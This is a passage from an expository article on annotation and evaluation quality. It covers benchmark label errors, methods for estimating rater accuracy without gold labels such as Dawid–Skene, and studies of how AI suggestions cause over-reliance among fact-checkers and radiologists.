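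Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The curve starts near *c* for very weak models and approaches *d* for very strong ones. Stronger models should match a label more often if it is right and less often if it is wrong. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice, with *d* fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the item if the fit was better with *d* at 0.

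Land and Bikel found that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled. They relied on AI models for this check as well as for the method itself, using GPT-5.4 to combine several strong models' assessments. Both the method and the check would miss an error that all the strong models share.

They traced the wrong labels to three main causes. Some came from mechanical rules, which could mark a response as better for meeting a formal requirement even when another response did more of what the user wanted. Others were copied from older datasets, and the rest were for items with no single defensible answer.

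Flagging gold labels that disagree with models' answers can produce many false alarms. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged a question when at least half the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the gold label. An automated verifier then checked about 1,000 flagged questions and found the gold label wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%. Replacing the gold labels with the models' answers would have introduced more than twice as many errors as it fixed.

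AI models can also catch problems that human reviewers miss. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents an auditing tool that found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, including some that made tasks impossible. The benchmark's creators later confirmed all 12. Using five models to audit 50 complex tasks cost less than $15, although experts still have to review what the tool finds.

### Keeping only the unanimous items

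A project can avoid most disputes by keeping only the items on which all its experts agreed, but this makes the gold set easier than the real work. Suppose that 80% of posts are easy and 20% are hard, and that three experts each label 95% of the easy posts and 60% of the hard ones correctly, with independent errors. On a yes-or-no question, all three will agree on 86% of the easy posts but only 28% of the hard ones. Keeping only the posts they agree on cuts the share of hard ones from 20% to under 8%.

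A fourth rater with the same abilities would be right on 88% of the original posts but would match 92% of the gold labels in the filtered set. The filtered set would also contain some wrong labels, because all three raters would have made the same mistake on about 23% of the remaining hard posts.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI assistants that remember a user's preferences, such as a fondness for emojis, leave them out when they are unsuitable, for instance in a letter to a tax official. Three of the authors labelled each preference as suitable or unsuitable for a given situation, and the team kept only the unanimous cases, which removed 5.7% of the candidates. The team had also cut the situations from 49 to 39, mainly by excluding those where people's judgements were likely to vary. One excluded situation was a negotiation with an ex-partner over shared responsibilities.

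The filtering suits the benchmark's purpose. The ten models tested still applied unsuitable preferences 38% to 86% of the time, and putting jokes in a loan application is clearly a mistake. But the same items would be a poor test for human raters who will have to judge messages to ex-partners. Klie and colleagues recommend finding out why raters disagree before removing any items, and improving the guidelines where possible.

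### Items with no single right answer

Some disputed items are merely hard, while others have more than one defensible answer. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that annotation projects were wrong to assume that every item has one true label and that disagreement means poor work. In 2022, Barbara Plank called such disagreement "human label variation" and argued that researchers should study it instead of treating it as noise. Valerio Basile and others, who call this approach perspectivism, want projects to keep every rater's labels and use them in training and evaluation, partly because a majority vote can erase the views of a minority. If nine raters find a joke about a religious group harmless and the tenth, the only member of that group, finds it offensive, the majority label omits the tenth rater's view.

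There are also good reasons to want one adjudicated label. A moderator has to remove a post or leave it up, and an examiner has to decide which answers count as right before marking a test. Klie and colleagues point out that even when an item has no single true label, it is often easy to tell that a particular label is wrong. Keeping every label would preserve those mistakes. Accurately measuring how raters split on an item also takes many raters. With ten, a 60–40 split has a margin of error of about 31 points.

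Which approach is better depends largely on the item. Whether a database query returns the right rows has one correct answer. But in an example from *Modernizing Ground Truth*, two experienced teachers might disagree, both with good reasons, about whether a tutor's hint is useful support or gives away the answer. Land and Bikel suggest that items without a stable answer may still be useful for training models, where noise averages out over many examples, but are unsuitable for ranking models.

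One workable compromise is to split a vague question into narrower ones. In a study by Arhin and colleagues, described in *Beyond Agreement*, raters gave each possibly toxic text three labels. The first depended only on whether the text contained offensive words, the second allowed for context, and the third depended on how the text would come across if said by a member of the group it mentioned. This didn't always improve agreement, but it made clear which question each label answered.

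Another option is to change the form of the judgement. Henkel and Hills, also cited in *Beyond Agreement*, asked raters which of two students' answers was better instead of asking them to categorise each answer. For short answers about a text, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.66 to 0.80, and accuracy increased by 13%.

Raters can also give more than one label and say how confident they are. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a maths lesson in which a student's error may appear on the screen or become clear only from the tutor's reply. Raters mark whether there was an error, whether the evidence was explicit or implicit, and whether they are sure.

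For numerical scores, experts can agree on a range, such as 3 to 4 out of 5, and accept any score within it. Someone who picks scores at random will land in a range of two scores 40% of the time and a range of three scores 60% of the time, so the pass mark should take the width of the range into account.

A project with many labels per item can give partial credit instead. If 60% of a panel call a joke mockery, a rater who agrees with them scores 0.6 and one who disagrees scores 0.4. Even the best answer then scores less than 1, so the project should compare each rater's total with the highest possible total. This scoring also rewards siding with the majority, so it is a poor way to find someone who notices what most people miss.

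### Do the labels predict what they should?

Thomas and colleagues describe a team that labels students as engaged when they raise their hands, and so overlooks those who pay attention quietly. Another expert using the same definition would make the same mistake, but checking whether the labels predict how much students learn might reveal it.

*Beyond Agreement* reports a check of this kind, using answers from people learning to tutor. The learners wrote what they would say to a student who had made a mistake, and answered multiple-choice questions on the same skill. If the scores for the written answers measured that skill, they should correlate with the multiple-choice results.

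| Who scored the written answers | Correlation with multiple-choice scores |
|---|---|
| Humans | 0.421 |
| GPT-4o | 0.406 |
| LearnLM, a model designed for education | 0.477 |

Thomas and colleagues conclude that the models' scores were about as predictive as the human scores. The data don't show that LearnLM was better, because the study had only 88 learners and the 95% confidence interval for the human figure runs from about 0.23 to 0.58. An advantage of this method is that it doesn't treat human scores as the standard for judging the models. But the multiple-choice questions need their own correct answer key, and the two sets of scores may be related partly because both reflect reading ability.

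Labels can predict the expected outcome even when they don't measure what they are meant to. In an example from *Modernizing Ground Truth*, raters mistake frustration for confusion, but their labels may still predict poor results because the two states often occur together. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether each label predicts something specific, such as a particular type of error.

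A more demanding check is to build something with the labels and test whether it works. Tutor CoPilot, an AI system based on expert teaching strategies, suggests what tutors might say next. In a controlled trial, students made more progress when their tutors used it, especially when those tutors had low ratings. This is good evidence that the system helped, but weaker evidence that its labels for teaching strategies were correct, because the researchers didn't link particular strategies to students' progress. A trial could test the labels more directly by comparing two versions of the system that differ only in the labels used to train them.

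## Estimating accuracy when no gold labels exist

Many projects have no gold labels. They can still estimate each rater's accuracy from how often raters agree, provided at least three raters label the same items and make their mistakes independently. Agreement alone can't establish accuracy, so these estimates can be badly wrong if the raters' mistakes aren't independent.

### Three raters, three agreement rates

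Take a set of yes-or-no items, half of them truly yes, and raters who are equally accurate on both kinds. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂, their agreement rate is

$$A_{12} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

The algebra is simpler if accuracy is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1, using *u* = 2*a* − 1. Then

$$2A_{12} - 1 = u_1u_2$$

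One agreement rate can't separate two raters. If they agree on 74% of items, their accuracies might be 90% and 80%, or 100% and 74%. A third rater adds two more agreement rates but only one more unknown, and the three equations have a solution:

$$u_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}}$$

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| Raters 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
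| Raters 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

For rater 1, this gives √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derive the same result in terms of error rates. They also assume that every rater does better than chance. Without that assumption there is a second solution, because raters with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same three agreement rates.

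The method needs a lot of items. With 100 items, the margin of error for rater 1's accuracy is roughly 16 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about 5. About 150 items with perfect gold labels would give the same precision as 1,000 items without them.

### Raters who favor one label

The simple formula can also fail if raters are more accurate on one label than on the other. Suppose three raters all lean towards yes, and each labels 95% of the true yes items correctly but only 65% of the true no items. Each is 80% accurate on a balanced set, but the formula estimates 84%. Three raters who said yes to everything without reading would always agree, so the formula would estimate their accuracy at 100% when they were right only half the time.

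*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) explains that raters' errors can be independent among the yes items and among the no items without being independent overall. If all the raters make more errors on no items, knowing that one rater got an item wrong makes it more likely that the item was a no, and therefore that the others got it wrong too.

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, avoid this problem by using covariances instead of agreement rates. If yes counts as +1 and no as −1, the covariance between two raters' answers is

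$$q_{12} = (2\pi_1 - 1)(2\pi_2 - 1)(1-b^2)$$

Here π is a rater's balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on true yes items and on true no items, and *b* is the share of true yes items minus the share of true no items. A rater who always says yes has zero covariance with everyone, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 50%. The covariances rank the raters even when *b* is unknown, as long as most raters are better than chance.

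A modest bias may not matter much in practice. *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* applies a related model to readings of elbow X-rays. The model assumes that raters are equally accurate on positive and negative cases, but in tests on 1,200 simulated datasets, its estimates were still fairly accurate when this assumption was false.

### The Dawid–Skene model

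*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses the more general problem of estimating the error rates of people who compile patient records when nobody knows the patients' true answers, which can fall into more than two categories.

Their model gives each rater a confusion table, which shows how often the rater uses each label for each true label. For example, this rater often mistakes negative posts for neutral ones:

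| True label | Says positive | Says neutral | Says negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Neutral | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Negative | 2% | 38% | 60% |

If the project knew the true labels, it could fill in the tables by counting. If it knew the tables, it could work out the most likely true labels. Since it knows neither, it alternates between them:

1. Guess the true label of each item, usually by majority vote.
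2. Treat the guesses as true, and fill in every rater's confusion table. Also calculate how common each label is.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each possible label for each item.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that item *i* has true label *k* is proportional to

$$\pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(z_{im} \mid k)$$

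where π<sub>k</sub> is now the share of items with label *k*, *z<sub>im</sub>* is rater *m*'s answer, and θ<sub>m</sub> is the entry in that rater's table for giving this answer when the truth is *k*. In the next round of step 2, an item with a 70% chance of being negative counts as 0.7 of a negative item.

Suppose that the three labels are equally common and that the rater in the table calls a post neutral. A second rater, who is right 80% of the time and splits their errors evenly between the other two labels, calls it negative. The chance of getting these two answers is 0.38 × 0.80 = 0.304 if the post is truly negative, 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 if it is neutral, and 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.008 if it is positive. The post therefore has a 76% probability of being negative, although a simple vote would have been tied.

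A project can reduce a confusion table to a single score by averaging its diagonal, as *CROWDLAB* (2022) does, which gives 80% for the rater in the table. This average weights every label equally, so it can differ from the share of posts the rater labels correctly. If 80% of posts were neutral and the rest were split evenly among the other labels, the same rater would be right 87% of the time.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model when several raters label the same items and may each have their own systematic bias. *BayesPath* (2026) adapts it to an AI system that labels several views of each tissue slide. The method identified the system's main errors, such as mistaking heart for muscle, without using the true labels. However, it used an initial estimate for each slide as well as the repeated answers.

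The loop always improves the fit to the data, but it can settle on a solution that is better than those nearby without being the best overall. Starting from a poor majority vote makes this more likely. Parisi and colleagues got better results when they started from their covariance method instead of a majority vote.

The model also assumes that, among items with the same true label, each rater has the same error rates on every item and raters err independently of one another (*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, 2021). *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this independence the model's key assumption.

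### Raters who share errors

Suppose rater 1 works alone and is right 90% of the time, while raters 2 and 3 both copy a source that is right 70% of the time. The source might be a colleague, a misleading guide or a model's suggestion. The copiers agree with each other on every item and with rater 1 on 66% of items.

| Rater | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1, independent | 90% | 66% |
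| 2, copier | 70% | 100% |
| 3, copier | 70% | 100% |

The best rater now looks like the worst. More items won't help, because the formula would give the same answer with a million. The Dawid–Skene loop produces the same error if it starts from a majority vote. The copiers always form the majority, so their tables show no errors, and re-estimating the labels from those tables gives the majority labels again.

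Much less copying can still make the estimates badly wrong. If raters 2 and 3 copied the source on only 19% of items and otherwise worked independently at 70% accuracy, the formula would give all three raters an estimated accuracy of 78%. If they copied any more often, it would rank them above rater 1.

Raters can share errors without copying each other. The three in the earlier majority-vote example were right 80% of the time but missed most of the sarcastic posts. If some of the posts that misled them were sincere praise that sounds mocking, so that the misleading posts were split evenly between the two labels, the formula would give an accuracy of 92%. Confusion tables wouldn't help, because the problem would be the same for both labels.

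*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* also describes GLAD, a model that allows for item difficulty. The probability that rater *m* labels item *i* correctly is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_m\beta_i}}$$

where α is the rater's ability and β is higher for easier items. This helps with items on which raters are unsure, but not with items that mislead most of them. An item with a negative β and a true label of yes produces exactly the same pattern of answers as an item with a positive β and a true label of no. The answers can't show which it is.

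Platanios and colleagues tried to relax the independence assumption. Three raters have seven unknown error rates (one for each rater, one for each pair erring together, and one for all three erring together) but only four agreement rates. They therefore choose the solution in which errors are as close to independent as possible. In tests on two real datasets, their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. But the "raters" were computer classifiers, some of which were deliberately given different information, such as a phrase's spelling or the words around it. In the copying example, this method would still give the wrong answer, because accuracies of 66%, 100% and 100% fit the data with no dependence.

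A fourth rater can reveal that some raters share errors. If all four are independent, the value of 2*A* − 1 for raters 1 and 4 times the value for raters 2 and 3 should equal the value for raters 1 and 2 times the value for raters 3 and 4. If the fourth rater is independent and 80% accurate, the first product is 0.48 and the second is 0.08. The answers fit equally well whether raters 2 and 3 share errors, or they are perfect and raters 1 and 4 share errors. Parisi and colleagues similarly show that a group of raters colluding on a false target produces a recognizable pattern in the covariances. Their method for combining answers can withstand such a group if it is small enough.

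A few gold labels can settle the question. Rater 1 and the copiers disagree on 34% of items, and rater 1 is right on 79% of those. If experts checked 20 of these disagreements, they should side with rater 1 about 16 times. If the copiers were perfect, the experts would never side with rater 1.

### Labels given within a minute of each other

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, studied how agreement varied with the time between raters' labels. After some training, three students who were native speakers of Setswana labelled 3,565 tweets by sentiment in seven main batches. The software recorded the time of each label, and Abdulmumin and colleagues grouped the tweets by the time between the first and last of their three labels. For each group, they calculated a version of kappa that treats every sentiment category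 as equally likely by chance.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues think raters who label a tweet within minutes of each other are likely to have similar energy levels and read borderline cases similarly. These raters also have no sessions in between that might shift their standards. The paper recommends that raters finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label tweets together in live online sessions.

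The time gap is hard to separate from the order of the batches. The average gap was under a day in the first two batches but over 20 days in the last. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Two of the raters also began giving the same label many times in a row, which Abdulmumin and colleagues take as a sign of less careful work. Fatigue could explain some of the difference in the table. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would help separate the effect of time from that of fatigue.

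Another possible explanation is that raters working at the same time talked to each other or consulted the same source, but this is conjecture. The raters couldn't see one another's labels in the software, and the study reports no evidence that they communicated in other ways.

The study had no gold labels, so it can't show whether the labels with a kappa of 0.98 are more accurate. If live sessions lead raters to the same mistaken reading of borderline tweets, the three-rater formula will overstate every rater's accuracy. Scheduling raters together is therefore risky for a project that wants to estimate accuracy from agreement.

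### Self-agreement as a sign of expertise

Some scores give credit for self-agreement directly. *Empirical assessment of expertise* proposes the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index, which combines two characteristics that experts need. They must respond differently to different items (discrimination) and similarly to similar ones (consistency). For numerical ratings,

$$CWS = \frac{\text{variance between items}}{\text{variance between repeated ratings of the same item}}$$

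where both variances are the mean squares from a standard analysis of variance. The index improves on plain self-agreement in one important way. A marker who gives every essay a 4 has perfect self-agreement but no discrimination, so the index gives that marker no credit.

It rewards a marker who tells essays apart consistently but for the wrong reason. In this example, two markers each read four essays twice. Marker B prefers short essays, but the better essays are longer.

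| Correct mark | Marker A | Marker B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 3 | 8, 8 |
| 4 | 4, 3 | 6, 6 |
| 6 | 6, 7 | 4, 4 |
| 8 | 8, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Average miss** | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| **CWS index** | 23 | 92 |

Marker B ranks the essays backwards but scores four times as high. A marker who ranked them correctly but was always 2 points too harsh would not get a lower score for the harshness.

*Empirical assessment of expertise* reports two studies in which the index distinguished experts from nonexperts. The index has also done reasonably well on tasks with known answers. Twelve experienced golfers putted at a target from different distances, and their ranking on the index, calculated only from how far the ball travelled, correlated at 0.68 with their ranking on accuracy. Ranking them by how close they came to the group's average distance raised the correlation to 0.89. Both results make sense for people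 who can all see the target, but they may not carry over to raters who have a mistaken idea of what they are judging, such as sarcasm.

EffiARA, a software package for managing annotation projects, combines self-agreement with agreement between raters. As Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA*, describe it, a rater's reliability is roughly

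$$\alpha \times \text{self-agreement} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{average agreement with peers}$$

The project chooses α, a weight between 0 and 1 (not Krippendorff's coefficient). All raters start with the same reliability score. The program then repeatedly recalculates the scores, giving more weight to agreement with reliable peers, and rescales them to average 1, until they converge.

With α at 0.5, a rater who makes the same mistakes every time might have a self-agreement of 1.0 and an average agreement with peers of 0.3, for a score of 0.65 before rescaling. A more accurate but less consistent rater, with a self-agreement of 0.7 and a peer agreement of 0.5, would score 0.60. Lowering α means that repeating mistakes raises a rater's score less, but making the same mistakes as peers raises it more. In the copying example, rater 1's average chance-corrected agreement with peers is 0.32, while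 each copier's is 0.66.

Cook and colleagues support EffiARA with two case studies. In the first, training a text classifier with reliability scores raised its F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.691 to 0.740. The gain is useful evidence that the scores can reduce noise. But unless the test labels came from a better source than the raters, a bias that the raters shared could also raise F1.

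In the second, a project used the scores to identify an unreliable rater and replaced that person with a more reliable one already on the team. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.396 to 0.465. Removing the rater who agrees least with the others will usually raise agreement, even if that rater was right.

### When agreement does track accuracy

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) provides the best recent evidence in favor of judging raters by agreement. It tests whether an AI model can replace a human rater. The test repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human labels each, swaps one human label for the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the swap increases disagreement by significantly less than 10%, at the 5% significance level.

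Omar and colleagues compared the results with gold labels on 300 images from CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They used 45 configurations, each combining a model with a way of prompting it. Human raters were right 94% of the time on these images.

| | At least as accurate as the average human | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 8 | 0 |
| Failed | 1 | 36 |

All eight configurations that passed were at least as accurate as the average human, and the test rejected all 36 that were less accurate. This would be very unlikely if agreement had little to do with accuracy here, even though the configurations aren't independent, since many use the same model with different prompts, and this is only one set of images.

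Photographs of animals and vehicles suit the test because people usually label them correctly, so a model that makes many mistakes will often disagree with the human labels. Simulations suggest that the test can also tolerate some errors shared by humans and models. Omar and colleagues gave each simulated item a tempting wrong answer, which both the humans and the model chose in at least half of their errors. Models that were worse than the humans passed only 2% of the time. But the simulated humans still answered correctly at least half the time, so the right answer remained the most common one overall.

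A model or a new rater can pass by making the same mistakes as most people. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that the model shares with the human raters. They also advise against using it when the human raters' alpha is below 0.2. In simulations where human agreement was below 0.05, a model that answered at random passed 62% to 92% of the time.

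## How seeing a model's answer changes a rater's accuracy

Many projects now show raters a model's suggested answer before they judge an item, usually to save time. The suggestion can make a rater more or less accurate. Anchoring is the pull of a suggested answer on a rater's judgement, and it helps when the suggestion is right. Over-reliance means following a wrong suggestion when the rater would have done better alone. Both raise the rater's agreement with the model. Raters who see the same suggestion can also all make the same mistake, so a project can no longer estimate their accuracy from how often they agree with each other.

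### Why agreement can rise while accuracy falls

On a yes-or-no item, a rater can be right by agreeing with a model that is right or by disagreeing with a model that is wrong. Let *m* be the model's accuracy, *g* the share of items on which the rater and the model agree, and *x* the share on which they agree and are both wrong. The rater then agrees with a right model on *g* − *x* of the items. The model is wrong on 1 − *m* of them, and the rater disagrees with it on all of those except *x*. The rater's accuracy is therefore

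$$a = (g-x) + (1-m-x) = g + 1 - m - 2x$$

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a rater judges 100 items, first alone and then with the model's suggestions visible.

| | Working alone | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the model, model right | 72 | 78 |
| Disagrees with the model, model right | 8 | 2 |
| Agrees with the model, model wrong | 2 | 17 |
| Disagrees with the model, model wrong | 18 | 3 |
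| **Agreement with the model** | 74% | 95% |
| **Accuracy** | 90% | 81% |

The formula gives the same results, 0.74 + 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.90 without suggestions and 0.95 + 0.20 − 0.34 = 0.81 with them. For a fixed model, the rater's accuracy falls whenever more than half of the added agreements are on items the model got wrong, as 15 of the 21 were here.

Agreement between raters would also rise, even though the labels would be less accurate. If a second rater behaved the same way, and the two made their mistakes independently within each kind of item, they would agree on 82% of items without suggestions and 91% with them.

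A rater who usually agrees with the model must have an accuracy close to the model's. Their accuracies can differ only because of items on which they disagree, so the rater's accuracy must be within 1 − *g* of *m*. A rater who agrees with this model 95% of the time must therefore be between 75% and 85% accurate. At lower agreement, the range can be much wider. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they reject only its wrong answers, and 33.3% if they reject only right ones.

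The same result comes from counting changed answers. The suggestions corrected 6 of the rater's wrong answers and spoiled 15 right ones, for a net loss of 9. If a rater can't tell good suggestions from bad and accepts a share *s* of all those that contradict their own answer, the change in accuracy is

$$s\,(m - a_0)$$

where *a*<sub>0</sub> is the rater's accuracy alone. Such a rater moves part of the way from their own accuracy towards the model's, which is an improvement if the model is better and a loss if it is worse.

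With more than two options, the rater and the model can both be wrong in different ways. If that happens on a share *y* of the items, accuracy is

$$a = g + 1 - m - 2x - y$$

Suppose a post is negative, the rater calls it neutral and the model suggests positive. If the rater switches to positive, they now agree with one of the model's errors, but their accuracy doesn't change because both answers are wrong. The "more than half" rule can therefore exaggerate the harm when there are several options. Counting the wrong answers that became right and the right answers that became wrong still measures the change in accuracy correctly.

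### Ten ways of helping fact-checkers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested how different kinds of AI help affect raters judging whether single sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were factually accurate. The test set had 1,918 sentences, and the gold label for each was the majority verdict of three raters trained in fact-checking. The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations as evidence, explain its reasoning and give a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence, took its most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that gave this verdict as its confidence.

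In the first wave, 475 crowdworkers rated the sentences without help. Their individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the model's verdicts 87.7%. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the model's verdict for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, better than either alone. That figure may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences.

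The second wave tested whether the assistant could still help raters on those 280 sentences, where it did worse than they did. Each of the ten conditions had a separate group of about 72 raters. One group worked without the assistant. The others saw various combinations of the assistant's search results, evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence, or a "debate" between two outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

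| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgements | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for raters without help, but only 67.3% fits the split between right and wrong verdicts.

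Raters who saw the model's evidence, reasoning and judgements did much better than unaided raters when the model was right and much worse when it was wrong. Their lower scores on sentences the model got wrong were statistically significant, whether or not they also saw its confidence score. Raters who saw only judgements and confidence also did significantly worse on these sentences. Those who saw only the overall judgement, or reasoning without judgements, scored lower on them too, but not significantly.

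If every rating is treated as either accurate or inaccurate, unaided raters agreed with the model on about 58% of the sentences. Agreement rose to 62% when raters saw evidence, and to 74% when they also saw the reasoning and judgements. Accuracy rose from 67% to 73% with evidence but fell to 70% when the reasoning and judgements were added, so the raters who agreed with the model most were not the most accurate.

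Evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It raised accuracy when the model was right and did not detectably lower it when the model was wrong, possibly because a wrong verdict can come with good quotations. Search results without selected evidence (68.7%) and debate (64.9%) made little difference, although debate gave raters twice as much text as the next longest format. Jain and colleagues suspect that raters may have ignored both.

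I consider the benefit of evidence promising but unsettled. Its *p*-value was 0.023, but nine kinds of help were compared with the baseline, so at least one result that strong would occur by chance perhaps one time in five. A follow-up with more raters again gave good results for evidence. Replacing the first wave's unaided ratings with these raters' majority votes raised the combined accuracy on all 1,918 sentences from 89.3% to 91.3%. But some of these raters had taken part in earlier rounds, and no unaided group worked at the same time, so practice may explain part of the gain.

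The third wave shows how much practice can matter. Raters from the same pool had more experience by then, and without help they were right 82.7% of the time on the whole test set. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, unaided raters scored 74.1%, while those who saw the assistant's full output, including its judgements and confidence, scored 70.0%. Seeing only the evidence no longer made a significant difference. These results fit the formula for a rater who can't tell good suggestions from bad. The model was still right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so more accurate raters could lose more accuracy by following it.

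Raters over-relied on the model even though they read in the tutorial that it made mistakes and saw the warning again above each output. Jain and colleagues also offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. On the sentences that the model got wrong, unaided raters were 67.1% accurate with the bonus, compared with 61.4% without it. But the bonus didn't reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the model's reasoning and judgements.

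### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

Raters may also accept a wrong suggestion because rejecting it takes more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 crowdworkers, who checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct, but Beck and colleagues had written the suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models make. Half of the raters only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

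As expected, raters who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but a regression that controlled for other factors found no difference. The abstract presents the extra work as a cause of over-reliance. That fairly describes how raters treated wrong suggestions, but the results don't show that the requirement made the labels worse overall. A project should still avoid the requirement if missed errors are its main concern, and Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them.

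Raters' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the raters had answered six questions about AI and automation. Sceptical raters were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions, and the pattern remained after controlling for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. But attitudes weren't randomly assigned, and sceptical raters had a strong advantage in this experiment because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong.

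Suppose a sceptic catches 10 percentage points more of the wrong suggestions than an enthusiast but also rejects 5 points more of the right ones. The sceptic's accuracy is 3.6 points higher if four in seven suggestions are wrong, but 4.3 points lower if one in twenty is wrong. Hiring only sceptics could therefore reduce accuracy if the model is usually right.

Raters who first saw three wrong suggestions treated later ones much like raters who first saw three right ones. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% didn't help. The type of mistake made a large difference. Raters caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the task's definitions. They may have deferred to the AI on the definitions, or they may not have understood them. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't separate these explanations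 or show whether the suggestions helped overall.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Experience partly protects raters from wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

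| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These large gaps compare the radiologists' scores after right and wrong suggestions, and don't show how they would have done alone. The gaps may reflect right suggestions raising scores as well as wrong ones lowering them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

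A newer experiment found an even larger difference between training levels. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was deliberately wrong in half of the readings. Early-stage trainees chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, 77.3% of the time when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced trainees' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. For malignant cases, early-stage trainees' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%.

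This is limited evidence that advanced trainees can safely ignore bad advice, because each group had only ten people and they read descriptions instead of images. A risk estimate would be easier to resist when it contradicts a clear written finding than when it concerns a faint shadow. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, a radiology newsletter, describes a study in Milan in which readers followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in around a third of cases.

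Experienced readers can also miss cancers when an AI tool fails to flag them. In July 2026, a University of Nottingham team published an experiment that used real mistakes made by a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined the same 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the tool. On cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. *Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues from the same group, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

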